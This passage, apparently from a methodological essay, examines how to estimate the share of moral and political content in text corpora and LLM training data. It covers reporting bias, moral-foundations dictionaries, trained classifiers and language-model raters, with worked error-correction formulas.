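A low count of moral statements might mean that morality matters little in daily life, or that people agree about most of it and see no need to mention it. Researchers call the general problem reporting bias, a mismatch between how often things happen and how often people write about them. Gordon and Van Durme demonstrated it in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (2013) with counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" appeared about 15 times as often as "was on time". Some of those hits must be phrases like "it was late", but the same imbalance appeared when a program extracted claims about people from other texts. It extracted the claim that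 a person may be late 31,168 times and the claim that a person may be on time 14 times.

Their explanation draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers say as much as their listeners need and no more. People don't usually describe a man as having two legs, and for the same reason, a guest who comes home from a dinner party doesn't usually mention that they didn't steal anything. Atari and colleagues suggest that people who expect moral behavior may talk only about violations and unusually costly good deeds.

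Reporting bias therefore causes a count of moral text to miss rules that everyone follows, which may include the most important ones. It also skews the judgments that are counted toward scandals and disputed cases.

Gordon and Van Durme also point out that unstated knowledge leaves traces. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" shows that the speaker expected it to. Norms can leave traces of the same kind, as in this short story:

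*Priya reached the restaurant at twenty to eight. Her brother had finished the bread. "I'm so sorry," she said. "The bus broke down." He shrugged and handed her the menu, and when the bill came she paid for both of them.*

The story states no rule, and a coder would probably mark it non-moral, but a reader can infer a good deal from it. The two had agreed to meet earlier, or there would be nothing to apologize for. Keeping someone waiting calls for an apology, and people mention a cause outside their control because it partly excuses them. The brother's shrug shows that the offense was small. Paying the bill looks like a way of making up for it, though Priya may just be generous. A reader can't tell which from one story, but might be able to from thousands of stories about people who arrive late.

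### Learning a rule from reactions

Defenders of the density argument can therefore reply that a model can infer the rule from how people react, even if the text never states it. Reporting bias does less harm here than one might expect. Web text is a very poor guide to how often people are late, but a model can learn the norm from stories about what happens when someone is late. Writers' preference for violations even helps, because it produces more of these stories.

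People also seem to learn many norms this way. Leibo and colleagues argue that people can learn from a sanction just by hearing about it in gossip, without suffering or seeing it themselves. This matters most for norms that people can't state precisely. In countries where diners tip, most people can recognize an insulting tip, but few could give a formula covering every restaurant and quality of service. A model might still learn the pattern from a corpus full of waiters' complaints.

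The learner has to recognize sanctions. Leibo and colleagues retell how the anthropologist Jean Briggs, while living with Inuit people in northern Canada, repeatedly missed their warnings about showing emotion in public, so her hosts had to make the warnings stronger. A model could similarly miss the disapproval of communities that express it quietly and appear little in its training text. Rules that people almost never break, or break only in private, would leave few reactions to learn from.

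If the reply is right, models should know norms that people rarely state. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, using 555 combinations of a behavior and a place, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. They asked models to predict the average ratings from 555 Americans, each of whom had scored 50 of the combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). GPT-4.5's predictions explained 89% of the variance and were closer to the averages than any participant's ratings. Three other models from 2025 beat at least 96% of the participants.

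The comparison somewhat favored the models because they had to predict the average opinion, whereas people gave their own, so honest dissent counted as error. Still, the models' predictions plainly reflect a lot of information about everyday norms. However, all four models rated kissing at the movies as much more acceptable than people did. Strimling and colleagues suggest that fiction may often show romance in cinemas but rarely show anyone nearby being annoyed by it. If so, the error reflects reporting bias in which reactions get written down.

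Research on other kinds of unstated knowledge gives mixed support. *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) found that the colors language models associated with common objects matched the skewed mentions in text more closely than what people actually see. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) concluded that much larger models could overcome some of this bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, are less optimistic about models trained on images and captions. People caption a photo "at the game today!" and don't mention who is standing to the left of whom. Kamath and colleagues estimate that only 0.1% of captions in one web-scale dataset express a spatial relation, and they found that existing models trained on more of this data were no better at spatial reasoning.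 When they explicitly asked people to describe what came before or after the scene, 44 captions in 100 did so, up from 2.

Unstated norms are probably easier to learn from text than the details that captions omit. A story that doesn't state a rule often includes an apology for breaking it, but a caption that doesn't mention where people are standing usually gives no other clue. This is a guess about what the text contains, and Strimling and colleagues' results can't confirm it because they don't show where the models' knowledge came from. The models could also have learned many of the same norms from etiquette guides, which state them outright, or from their later training on human feedback.

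A better test would remove the stated rules from one training corpus and the described reactions from another, then compare the two models' knowledge of the rules. Researchers could also invent a custom and include it in the training text only through characters' reactions when someone breaks it. If the model then described breaches as wrong in settings absent from the stories, it must have inferred the rule.

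### From talk to web pages

The 4.7% and 2.2% figures can't be applied directly to web text, because web pages differ from talk in ways that push the rate both up and down. One difference is length. The average page in C4 is as long as about 15 of the Facebook posts, so the share of pages with some moral content should be well above 2.2% even if the share of text that is moral is no higher.

People also write web pages for strangers, so they often spell out norms that family and friends would take for granted, as in forum rules and advice columns. Writing for the public may encourage moralizing as well. Atari and colleagues chose private Facebook posts partly because people who want a wide audience, such as politicians on Twitter, may exaggerate their moral language. Leibo and colleagues say that sharing an outraged post is an easy way to show which group one belongs to. Much social media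 never reaches Common Crawl, though opinion columns and blogs do.

Editing could raise the rate of moral judgments, as when an essayist cuts the small talk and keeps the argument, or lower it, as when a company's lawyers cut anything that sounds like an accusation. Much of the web also has no counterpart in conversation. Product pages, the second-largest format that the WebOrganizer team found, seldom judge anyone's behavior.

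Gordon and Van Durme expected reporting bias to vary by genre, since a sports page and a business paper over-report different things. A single factor for converting rates in speech to rates on the web therefore seems unlikely. The direct approach would be to give coders the same guide and a random sample of web pages, split into passages about as long as the snippets. No published study appears to have done this.

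## Counting moral words with dictionaries

A corpus with billions of pages is too large to label by hand. The simplest alternative is a moral dictionary, a list of words that a program looks up in a text. The program needs no training and can run on any amount of text, and a reader can check exactly which words produced a score. In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024) say that researchers who study morality in text often use these lists by default. Counting the moral words in a pretraining corpus this way would be easy, but it is much harder to turn that count into a share of moral text.

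### How a dictionary scores a text

The program splits a text into words and looks each one up. Some entries are whole words, and others are stems that end in an asterisk, so that "safe*" matches "safe", "safer" and "safety". Every entry belongs to a category, usually one of the five moral foundations, and each match adds one to that category's count. The program then divides each count by the length of the text. If a text of *N* words contains *n* words from a category, its score for that category is

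100 × *n* / *N*.

Suppose that a small dictionary lists "safe*" and "protect*" under care and "family" under loyalty, and that an online shop describes a product like this:

*Keep your family safe this winter. Our new smoke alarm protects every room and comes with a sealed ten-year battery.*

The description has 20 words. "Safe" and "protects" give it a care score of 100 × 2/20 = 10, and "family" gives it a loyalty score of 5. By this count 15% of the words are moral, although the text contains no moral judgment. The shop is only trying to sell an alarm, though a generous reader might infer the norm that people should look after their families.

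A dictionary can just as easily miss moral content. The guide for coders in Trager, Ziabari and colleagues (2022), *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus*, presents a sports fan's post that begins "No matter what, it's [my team] forever!" as a clear expression of loyalty. The post scores zero because none of its words is in the small dictionary. Adding "team" might not help, because the brackets seem to stand for a team's name, and no list can include every club that people support.

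The choice of denominator also matters. *Moral reckoning* (Rehbein, Brauner and colleagues, 2025) compares the formula above with another common one, which divides each category's count by the number of moral words in the text. The smoke alarm example then scores 67% for care and 33% for loyalty, and it would get the same scores if those three words were the only moral ones in a 10,000-word manual. This version can show which foundation dominates a text, but not how much moral language the text contains. Rehbein and colleagues note that researchers often give no reason for choosing one formula over the other.

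Even the first formula's result depends on small decisions. Some programs drop very common words before measuring length. Dropping "your", "this", "our", "and", "with" and "a" from the description of the alarm would raise its total from 15% to 21%.

### Three word lists

Jesse Graham, Jonathan Haidt and Brian Nosek published the original Moral Foundations Dictionary in 2009, for a study of sermons in American churches. According to Wheeler, McGrath and Haslam's *Twentieth century morality*, six researchers collected associations, synonyms and antonyms for the core ideas of each foundation, then removed words that were only distantly related or whose main meaning was not moral, such as "just". This left 295 words and stems, divided into virtues and vices. Kaur and Sasahara (2016), in *Quantifying moral foundations from various topics on Twitter conversations*, give "safe*" as an example of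 a care virtue and "kill" as a care vice. "Family" is a loyalty virtue. A separate list of 41 terms covers general morality, with words like "good", "evil" and "wrong*". Nguyen and colleagues put the dictionary at nearly 600 words, perhaps because they counted the written-out forms of each stem.

Jeremy Frimer and colleagues released a second version, MFD 2.0, in 2019. They chose new starting words for each foundation, then found related terms using a word embedding, a model that places words with similar uses close together. The resulting dictionary has 2,103 entries.

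Frederic Hopp and colleagues built the extended dictionary, or eMFD, by asking 557 crowd workers to highlight the parts of American news articles that expressed a given foundation. Each of its 3,270 words has five probabilities, one for each foundation, which reflect how often workers highlighted the word when looking for that foundation. A word with a probability of 0.3 for care and 0.15 for authority, for example, contributes to both scores. This allows for words that carry several moral meanings or only a faint one. The probabilities come from news, though, and may not suit recipes or product reviews.

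The three lists share few words. Nguyen and colleagues found only 281 words in both the original dictionary and MFD 2.0, and 89.5% of the words in the eMFD appear in neither. They also found odd gaps and associations. For example, MFD 2.0 includes "deify" but not "deified", and it assigns "father" to authority and "mother" to care.

Raw counts of eMFD matches are a poor measure of how common moral content is, because they mostly reflect text length. When Nguyen and colleagues applied the dictionaries to Reddit posts, the number of eMFD matches had a correlation of 0.98 with post length, compared with 0.59 for the original dictionary. The eMFD must therefore match many ordinary words.

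### Moral words in books and news

The first study with the original dictionary found more care and fairness words in liberal sermons, and more words about loyalty, authority and purity in conservative ones. Human coders who did not know where the passages came from confirmed the pattern. According to Rehbein and colleagues, the dictionary's makers had also tried it on party convention speeches, where it failed to pick out distinctive moral content. They chose sermons partly because preachers discuss morality openly.

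Wheeler and colleagues applied the method to the English part of Google Books, a far larger collection of about half a trillion words. They followed 304 terms from the original dictionary between 1900 and 2007. They expressed each term's relative frequency in each year as a percentage of its peak, then averaged these percentages across all the terms in a category.

The frequency of general morality words fell steeply from 1900 until about 1980 and then rose just as steeply. Purity words followed a similar pattern. Loyalty words rose through most of the century, authority words peaked in the late 1960s, and harm and care words rose after 1980. Fairness words had no consistent trend. When Wheeler and colleagues split the fairness list in half at random, one half tended to rise as the other fell.

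These trends can't be used to measure what share of the words in books are moral, because each term is scaled to its own peak, so a rare word counts as much as "good". Changes in the mix of books can also affect the trends. Wheeler and colleagues cite research suggesting that Google Books contains more scientific literature in later decades, which could by itself lower the frequency of words like "evil". More scientific literature might also raise the loyalty score, since "group" is a loyalty word and scientists often write about control groups. The rise in general moral words after 1980 is harder to explain this way, because more scientific literature should have made those words less frequent.

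The GDELT Project, which monitors news media around the world, scores articles with the eMFD. It reports how many words in each article appear in the dictionary, and users can divide this count by the article's length to get a density of moral words. Because the eMFD matches many ordinary words, the density is probably more useful for comparing articles than for estimating how much of the news is moral. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for Common Crawl or C4.

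### How often a moral word marks a moral passage

Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, provide unusually direct evidence on false alarms because they had people read the passages that a dictionary found. They expanded a list of 130 German words, such as those for "freedom" and "guilt", to 3,000. They then collected passages of about five sentences from seven genres of German text, each containing at least one listed word. Two annotators with a background in linguistics judged each passage independently, and an expert settled disagreements.

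The annotators were looking for moralizations, which Becker and colleagues define as uses of a moral value to support a stated or implied demand. For example, an attack on a mayor for staying silent about child poverty while championing prestige projects is a moralization, but a neutral report that researchers have collected data on child poverty isn't, even though it contains some of the same words.

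Of 11,503 passages, 21.2% were moralizations. The share varied greatly by genre.

| Genre | Passages judged to be moralizations |
|---|---|
| Parliamentary debates | 36.1% |
| Newspaper commentaries | 33.6% |
| Interviews | 32.5% |
| Letters to the editor | 27.8% |
| Court reports | 12.1% |
| Wikipedia discussions | 7.3% |
| Non-fiction books | 5.5% |

All of these figures are probably too low. Three experts rechecked passages in the test set that the annotators had rejected and found that many were moralizations. The share of moralizations in the test set is 44.7%, compared with about 18% in the rest of the corpus. The definition also excludes moral judgments that don't include a demand, so the share of passages with some moral content must be higher still. The figures also depend on who labels the passages. In a subset of 150 passages, student assistants labeled 23% to 24% as moralizations,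 while more experienced project members averaged 38%.

A passage with a moral word was more than six times as likely to be a moralization in a parliamentary debate as in a non-fiction book. Historians, for example, often describe oppression and war without urging the reader to do anything. This difference between genres matters more than the overall rate. A web corpus mixes genres at least as different as these, so no single correction could turn its count of moral words into a count of moral passages.

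Requiring several moral words would reduce the false alarms. Among passages that nearly all annotators and language models classified the same way, 90% of the moralizations contained at least five moral words or phrases, compared with 25% of the others. But those were the easy cases, and the stricter rule would miss judgments too short to contain several moral words.

### What the lists miss

Becker and colleagues collected only passages containing a listed word, so their corpus can't be used to measure how much moral text contains no listed words. Rehbein and colleagues instead had two trained coders read sections of German party manifestos on migration, culture and the media, and mark every phrase that presented something as moral or immoral. The coders found about 1,100 phrases in fewer than 18,000 tokens, or roughly one every 16 tokens. About a fifth of the phrases named an abstract value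 such as freedom. The rest described acts and goals, such as saving the planet, and most of these contained no strongly moral words.

They then checked whether the dictionaries agreed with the coders about which texts stressed which foundation. The two coders' scores correlated with each other at 0.79 to 0.98, depending on the foundation. No dictionary correlated significantly with the coders on all four foundations that could be tested. The best, an English list designed for political text, did so on three. The sample was small, so a modest correlation could easily have failed to reach significance, and the English dictionaries were applied to translations. But manifestos are full of moral argument, and a method that performs poorly on them is unlikely to do better on ordinary web pages.

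False alarms and misses can be combined in one equation. Let *π* be the share of passages that are truly moral. Let *R* be the dictionary's recall, the share of moral passages that it flags, and let *F* be the share of non-moral passages that it flags by mistake. The share it flags altogether is

*q* = *πR* + (1 − *π*)*F*.

Suppose that 5% of passages in a corpus are moral, and that the dictionary flags 80% of those and 25% of the rest. It then flags about 28% of all passages, and only one flagged passage in seven is moral. If the true share doubled to 10%, the flagged share would rise only to 30.5%. It would rise by almost exactly as much if the moral share stayed at 5% and *F*, the share of non-moral passages flagged, rose from 25% to 28%, for example because the corpus included more pages about smoke alarms.

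These rates are invented, but false alarms are easy to find. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 140-word post that a dictionary linked to authority only because it contained "refuse" once. The guide by Trager and colleagues contrasts treating people "fairly" with a "fairly universal protocol", where the word has no moral meaning. To measure *R* and *F* for a web corpus, researchers would have to hand-code a random sample of passages with and without moral words, separately for each genre. That sample would already give an estimate of *π*, so a weak dictionary would add little.

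### Words and the people who use them

An accurate count of moral words might still be a poor guide to the writers' values. Kennedy, Atari and colleagues (2021), in *Moral concerns are differentially observable in language*, tested the connection with 107,798 Facebook posts from 2,691 people who had filled in a questionnaire about their moral concerns. If moral words reflect moral concerns, people who care more about loyalty should use more loyalty words.

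According to Trager and colleagues' summary of the dictionary results, people with stronger concerns about care, fairness and purity used more of the corresponding words, but people with stronger concerns about authority and loyalty did not. Across all the methods Kennedy and colleagues tried, purity was the easiest concern to trace in people's language and fairness the hardest, so the link between concern about fairness and use of fairness words must be weak. Methods that used all of a person's words predicted the questionnaire answers better than methods restricted to explicitly moral words.

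This test checks whether words reveal a writer's concerns, not whether a passage contains a moral judgment. Someone who posts about a lazy colleague may be judging the colleague without being unusually concerned about fairness. But the result is a reason to be cautious about inferring what a corpus's writers value from the words they use. Many authority words could come from legal notices and staff handbooks, whose writers may care no more about authority than anyone else.

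People can also use a moral word to report someone else's view, or mean something different by it than others do. Rehbein and colleagues quote a conservative German politician who mentions the Greens' call for fair digital markets. A dictionary counts "fair" as if the speaker were endorsing it. Kraft and Klemmensen, in *Lexical Ambiguity in Political Rhetoric*, found that liberal and conservative politicians use the same moral terms with different meanings. A model trained on speech from both groups would be exposed to a dispute about what fairness requires, but a word count would show only that fairness terms are frequent.

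The choice of tool can reverse a finding. In *Moral Foundation Measurements Fail to Converge on Multilingual Party Manifestos*, Stecker and Hopp (2025) applied six ways of measuring moral foundations, three of them dictionaries, to 810 manifestos from 29 countries. On English versions of the same texts, most of the tools' scores were barely correlated. The clearest exception was the original dictionary and MFD 2.0. They then tested whether a party's position on cultural issues predicted its moral language. For the fairness foundation, the relationship was significantly positive with some tools and significantly negative with others.

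### Other languages

Most moral dictionaries are in English, and translating one word for word isn't enough, because a German or Spanish word may have moral uses that its English counterpart lacks, and a language with more word endings needs more entries. Rehbein and colleagues describe a political dictionary whose German part contains 18,652 word forms, of which 5,198 belong to a moral foundation.

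Stecker and Hopp scored Dutch, German and Spanish manifestos with translated versions of the original dictionary, then scored English translations of the same manifestos with the English version. Equivalent dictionaries would rank the manifestos in nearly the same order, but the rank correlations were between about zero and a little over 0.5. The German version did particularly badly on authority and purity. Methods that compare the overall meaning of a text with a few seed words or questionnaire items were more stable, with most correlations around 0.6 or higher.

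Rehbein and colleagues got a similar result with the political dictionary. On the same manifestos, scores from its German and English versions correlated at 0.81 for care but only 0.49 for authority. *Broadening the study of morality in multiparty settings through a novel dictionary* (Husson and Palma, 2025) proposes a procedure for translating such lists and validating the translations. Until researchers validate a translated list on web text, a difference in moral-word counts between an English and a German corpus could easily come from the dictionaries.

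### Where dictionaries still help

Dictionaries are more useful for comparing similar texts. If two collections have true moral shares *π*₁ and *π*₂, and the dictionary makes errors at the same rates in both, the difference between the flagged shares is

*q*₁ − *q*₂ = (*π*₁ − *π*₂)(*R* − *F*).

If a dictionary flags moral passages more often than non-moral ones, and its error rates are the same on two corpora, comparing the shares it flags will correctly show which corpus has more moral passages but understate the difference. Equal error rates are most plausible when the texts share a genre, a language and a period.

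The comparison of liberal and conservative sermons comes close to this. So does a comparison of two partisan news sites in the Psychonomic Society's *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary*, which found that Breitbart emphasized loyalty and authority while The Huffington Post emphasized care and fairness. Following one source or topic over a short period can also work, as when Amjadi and John used a moral dictionary to track 1.1 million English tweets about the war in Ukraine over its first 36 weeks. Comparing books across a century is harder because the kinds of book changed during that time.

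Researchers could use a dictionary to get a first indication of how quality filters affect moral text. They could take pages with the same topic and format, such as personal blogs about religion, and compare the density of moral words in the pages a filter keeps and the pages it drops. They would still need to read some pages from each group, because a filter that keeps encyclopedia articles more often than sermons would keep more neutral uses of words like "sin", and the dictionary's error rates would then differ between the two groups.

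Dictionaries also help researchers find moral passages for people to read. Trager and colleagues used moral seed words and word embeddings to choose half of their Reddit comments from those closest to moral language, much as Atari and colleagues did with Facebook posts. A sample chosen this way is good for studying moral language or training a classifier, but the share of moral comments in it doesn't measure their share on Reddit.

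## Classifiers, and their estimates on samples of training data

A classifier can avoid some of a dictionary's mistakes because it takes the whole passage into account. It can learn to treat "fair" as moral in a complaint about wages but not in a weather forecast. To build one, researchers have people label several thousand texts, then train a language model to predict the labels. The classifier can then label millions more documents, but its count reflects how the labelers tend to judge texts.

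### Labeled tweets and comments

Many moral classifiers for English are trained on one or both of two collections. One is the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus, which Joe Hoover and colleagues released in 2020. According to *Learning Moral Diversity* (Ren, Mitchell and Roughan, 2026), 23 trained annotators labeled its 35,108 tweets with the virtues and vices of the five moral foundations, or as non-moral. Most tweets have three or four sets of labels. The tweets cover seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, the #MeToo movement and the 2016 American election.

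The other collection is the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus, which contains 16,123 comments on American politics, French politics and everyday life. At least three people labeled each comment. Trager and colleagues trained 27 undergraduates for two months, then chose the five best to finish the labeling.

Neither collection is a random sample. Hoover's team chose topics that people were already arguing about, and Trager's team picked half of its comments for their moral language. From the American and everyday forums, it also kept only comments with a vote score of at least 10, which excludes most judgments that readers disliked. A classifier trained on either collection therefore learns from text quite unlike a typical web page.

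### How far annotators agree

Annotators often disagree about whether a post is moral, and even more about which foundation it expresses. Ren and colleagues report low to moderate agreement on the tweets, with the least on authority, loyalty and purity. On the Reddit comments, most ordinary kappa scores are low and look acceptable only after an adjustment for rare labels, which Atari and colleagues also used. Trager and colleagues accepted some disagreement because they wanted annotators to be consistent without ignoring their own beliefs to match everyone else.

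Anyone training a classifier has to turn these conflicting labels into one answer, and the rule they choose greatly affects how much moral content there seems to be. Trager and colleagues counted a label if at least half of a comment's annotators chose it. Nguyen and colleagues, who built their classifier, Mformer, from a slightly larger release of the same corpus, counted a label if at least one annotator chose it.

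| Foundation | Share of Reddit comments if one annotator is enough | Share if at least half must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 26.5% | 12.6% |
| Authority | 19.2% | 6.5% |
| Loyalty | 11.1% | 3.7% |
| Purity | 9.8% | 2.0% |

The more permissive rule doubles the share for care and raises it nearly fivefold for purity. It also makes the share depend on how many people read each comment. If three annotators each mislabeled 5% of non-moral comments at random, about 14% of those comments would get at least one moral label.

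Some of the disagreement is systematic. Ren and colleagues trained a standard classifier on the tweets, then added a component that learned how each annotator tended to label. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged items that are correct) and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

When the task was to predict a particular annotator's labels, the average F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.73, with the largest improvement for purity, from 0.56 to 0.73. A simpler version, which added three numbers per annotator to represent a general leaning toward virtue, vice or no label, reached an average of 0.67. Some annotators, then, see morality in more tweets than others do. Some groups of annotators also never labeled the same tweets, so part of the gain might come from an annotator's identity providing information about a tweet's topic.

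The more elaborate version did worse than the standard classifier at predicting the annotators' combined verdict, so modeling individual annotators isn't necessarily better for counting. But these results are a reason to report the moral share of a corpus as a range across annotators, because a single figure depends on who did the labeling. The Reddit annotators, for instance, were students at one private university who leaned liberal and came from wealthier families than the average American.

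### Mformer and the dictionaries

Nguyen and colleagues trained Mformer on both collections plus about 34,000 sentences from the news articles behind the eMFD dictionary. Mformer consists of five separate classifiers, one for each foundation, that each score a text between 0 and 1. They evaluated the scores by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

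On held-out texts from the same three sources, Mformer's AUC was between 0.83 and 0.85 for every foundation. It beat all three dictionaries and a simpler classifier, which scored 0.76 to 0.81. Performance varied a lot by source, reaching 0.91 for authority in tweets but only 0.71 to 0.75 across the foundations in news sentences. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the labels explain the low news scores, since the annotators had highlighted passages in whole articles and the researchers later cut these into sentences.

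They also tested Mformer on four collections that it had not trained on.

| Test collection | Mformer's AUC, lowest to highest foundation |
|---|---|
| 115 short descriptions of moral violations | 0.75–0.95 |
| 320 arguments from debate websites | 0.81–0.86 |
| About 29,000 crowd-written rules of thumb about behavior | 0.70–0.80 |
| About 11,000 rules of thumb about chatbots' answers | 0.65–0.75 |

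Mformer beat the dictionaries on nearly all of these tests, and the dictionaries often did little better than chance on the rules of thumb about behavior. This is good evidence for choosing the classifier over the dictionaries.

These tests are weaker evidence that Mformer could measure the moral share of a corpus. All four collections consist of moral material, so the tests mostly show whether Mformer can tell one foundation from another. None contains the recipes and product pages that Mformer would have to reject on the web. Nguyen and colleagues also treated thin morality as a negative example for every foundation, so Mformer was trained not to flag a comment like "that was wrong of him". Thin morality is the most common moral label in the Reddit corpus, with 2,414 comments.

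AUC also depends only on the order of the scores, but counting the posts that contain a given foundation requires a cutoff. In one analysis of Reddit posts, Nguyen and colleagues treated the top-scoring 20% as containing it. That works for comparing posts, but it fixes the share at 20% regardless of what the posts contain.

### Language models as raters

Instead of training a classifier, a researcher can ask a general-purpose language model whether a passage has moral content. This is easier to adapt to a new definition, because only the prompt has to change. Early results were mixed. *Do Language Models Understand Morality?* (Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì, 2024) tested a version of GPT-3 on the Reddit comments and reported overall F1 scores of 0.59 to 0.69. Those scores include the "non-moral" category, which covers most of the comments. GPT-3 never scored above 0.54 on any individual foundation,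 or above 0.12 on purity.

GPT-4 did better in *Large Language Models meet moral values* (Bulla, De Giorgis and colleagues, 2025), averaging 0.55 across the five foundations, more than seven points above GPT-3.5. It did best with two prompts, one to decide whether a comment was moral and another to identify which foundations it expressed. However, the test used only the clearer cases, because the researchers dropped the comments on French politics, on which annotators agreed too little, and any comment that only one person had labeled.

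Trager and colleagues compared small language models with BERT, an older and much smaller model that they trained on the Reddit labels. BERT scored 0.62 for care, while the best prompted model scored 0.44 when given five examples.

Other researchers use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which distinguishes 19 basic values that people treat as guiding principles, such as achievement, tradition, societal security and caring for people close to oneself. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, looked for these values in 74,231 sentences from news articles and political manifestos. Their best classifier trained for the task had an average F1 of 0.31, and their best language model without such training had 0.24. The classifier improved when given the whole document, but the language models mostly did worse. Short definitions of the relevant values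 helped both.

About half of the sentences have at least one value label, whereas coders marked only 4.7% of snippets of recorded speech as moral. The two figures come from different kinds of text and rely on different definitions. A sentence about a company's growth can express achievement without judging anyone, so a count of Schwartz values would be a poor substitute for a count of moral judgments.

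Today's language models would probably do better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, or the largest model that Yeste and Rosso tried, which dates from 2024. Yeste and Rosso describe their scores as a lower bound because they gave the models no examples. But a better model would still be scored against labels from people who disagree with one another.

### Why rare content is overcounted

A classifier with a mediocre F1 could still give an accurate count if it had as many false alarms as misses. The number of items it flags, divided by the number that truly belong, equals recall divided by precision, so the count is too high when recall exceeds precision and too low when recall is below precision.

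The number of comments a classifier flags can differ widely from the number annotators label. Trager and colleagues trained a classifier on tweets and ran it on the Reddit comments. For authority, its recall was 0.44 and its precision 0.23, so it flagged nearly twice as many comments as the annotators did. For loyalty, its recall was 0.23 and its precision 0.48, so it flagged about half as many. A researcher who trusted the classifier's counts would greatly overestimate how much Reddit users cared about authority relative to loyalty.

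Researchers also set cutoffs for purposes other than counting. Yeste and Rosso (2026) grouped the 19 values into broader categories in a second study of the same sentences, *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?* They chose each cutoff to catch as many true cases as possible while keeping precision at 40% or more on a separate set of sentences. This is a sensible way to find examples of a rare value, but a classifier with 80% recall and 40% precision would count twice as many cases as there are.

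Overcounting is the main danger when the content is rare, because there are so many negative documents in which a false alarm can occur. Suppose that 3% of the documents in a corpus are moral. A classifier catches 80% of them and correctly leaves 95% of the others unflagged, a rate called its specificity. Of every 10,000 documents, it flags

- 240 of the 300 moral ones, and
- 485 of the 9,700 others.

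The classifier flags 725 of the 10,000 documents, or 7.25%, and two thirds of those flags are wrong. The reported share is more than twice the true one, even though the classifier labels about 95% of documents correctly.

Researchers who know the error rates can correct the count by solving the earlier equation for dictionaries for the true share *π*. With *q* as the flagged share, *R* as the recall and *S* as the specificity (so the false-alarm rate *F* is 1 − *S*), the result is

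*π* = (*q* + *S* − 1) / (*R* + *S* − 1).

In the example, this gives (0.0725 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0225 / 0.75 = 3%, which is the true share.

The correction is very sensitive to specificity. With the same flagged share and recall, the corrected share of moral documents is 4.3% at a specificity of 96% and 1.7% at 94%. At 92% it is negative, because false alarms alone would have produced more flags than the classifier raised. Recall matters much less. Lowering it from 80% to 70% would raise the corrected share only from 3% to about 3.5%.

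### Error rates that don't carry over

Recall and specificity from a published test on tweets can be used to correct a count of web pages only if the classifier makes errors at the same rates on both, and there is good evidence that the rates would differ.

In Trager and colleagues' experiment, the classifier for care caught 74% of true cases in tweets but only 35% in Reddit comments. For loyalty, recall fell from 52% to 23%. Web pages differ from tweets far more than Reddit comments do, since tweets and Reddit comments are both short, informal posts. Different teams labeled the two collections, which may explain part of the drop. A count on web pages would have the same problem if the researchers wanted to know how their own coders would label the pages.

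A classifier's performance can vary with the subject, even within Reddit. Bulla, Gangemi and Mongiovì trained a classifier on comments about American politics. Its F1 for care was 0.53 on comments about everyday life but 0.23 on comments about French politics. The labels are rarer in the comments about French politics, which by itself lowers F1, but probably not by that much.

Specificity could be higher or lower on web pages than on tweets. False alarms might be less common on the web, because a page selling batteries looks less like moral content than a non-moral tweet about Black Lives Matter does. But the web also includes criminal statutes, Bible concordances and guides to killing monsters in video games, which are rare in the tweets the classifier was trained on and could cause more false alarms.

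Differences in text length also cause errors. Mformer's training texts averaged 27 tokens, while the average page in C4 has about 430. A researcher could split such a page into 16 pieces and call it moral if the classifier flagged any of them. But with 95% specificity per piece and independent errors, this method would mislabel 56% of entirely non-moral pages as moral.

### Political content in three families of training data

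The closest thing to a full estimate concerns politics. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025; since revised) estimates how many documents in several training corpora lean politically left or right. The corpora are Dolma3 and Dolmino3, used in successive stages of pretraining the open model Olmo 3; RefinedWeb, used for Falcon2; and the Pile, used for Pythia. The three families of data have little overlap.

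They drew a random sample of 200,000 documents from each corpus (500,000 from Dolma3), excluding code and mathematics collections and non-English text. Two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, then labeled each document as left, right or neutral. "Neutral" covers documents with no political content and political documents with no clear lean.

| Corpus | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Total |
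|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 6.0% |
| Dolmino3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 4.9% |
| RefinedWeb | 3.13% | 1.38% | 4.5% |
| The Pile | 4.46% | 1.75% | 6.2% |

On average, political documents make up 5.4% of a corpus. Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every corpus, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one. The data used after pretraining to train Olmo 3 to follow instructions has a smaller share of political documents (about 2.5%) but leans left more strongly.

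With samples this large, chance shifts each total by only about a tenth of a percentage point, so the classifier's errors matter much more. Ceron and colleagues tested their pair of models on 2,923 news articles that people had labeled. The models identified 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. On 145 documents from a web corpus, they identified 81% and 89%, but the researchers had chosen those documents for their closeness to policy issues and included no neutral ones. As a result, it is unknown how often the models wrongly flag ordinary web pages.

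The models wrongly flagged 14% of the neutral news articles. If that rate held for the corpora, false alarms would account for more than the 5.4% of documents flagged, and the correction formula would give a negative share. The false-alarm rate on web pages must therefore be much lower, at most about 6%. The true share could still be anywhere from close to zero, if nearly every flag were wrong, to about 8%, if no flags were wrong and the models missed documents at the same rate as in the news test. The low end is unlikely because the flagged documents cover subjects such as elections, climate change and policing.

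When one model labeled a document as left or right and the other labeled it as neutral, Ceron and colleagues counted it as political. They accepted the extra false alarms because a later step could remove them. Each model alone wrongly flagged only 9% or 10% of the neutral news articles. The rule was reasonable for finding political documents, but a stricter one would have been better for estimating their share.

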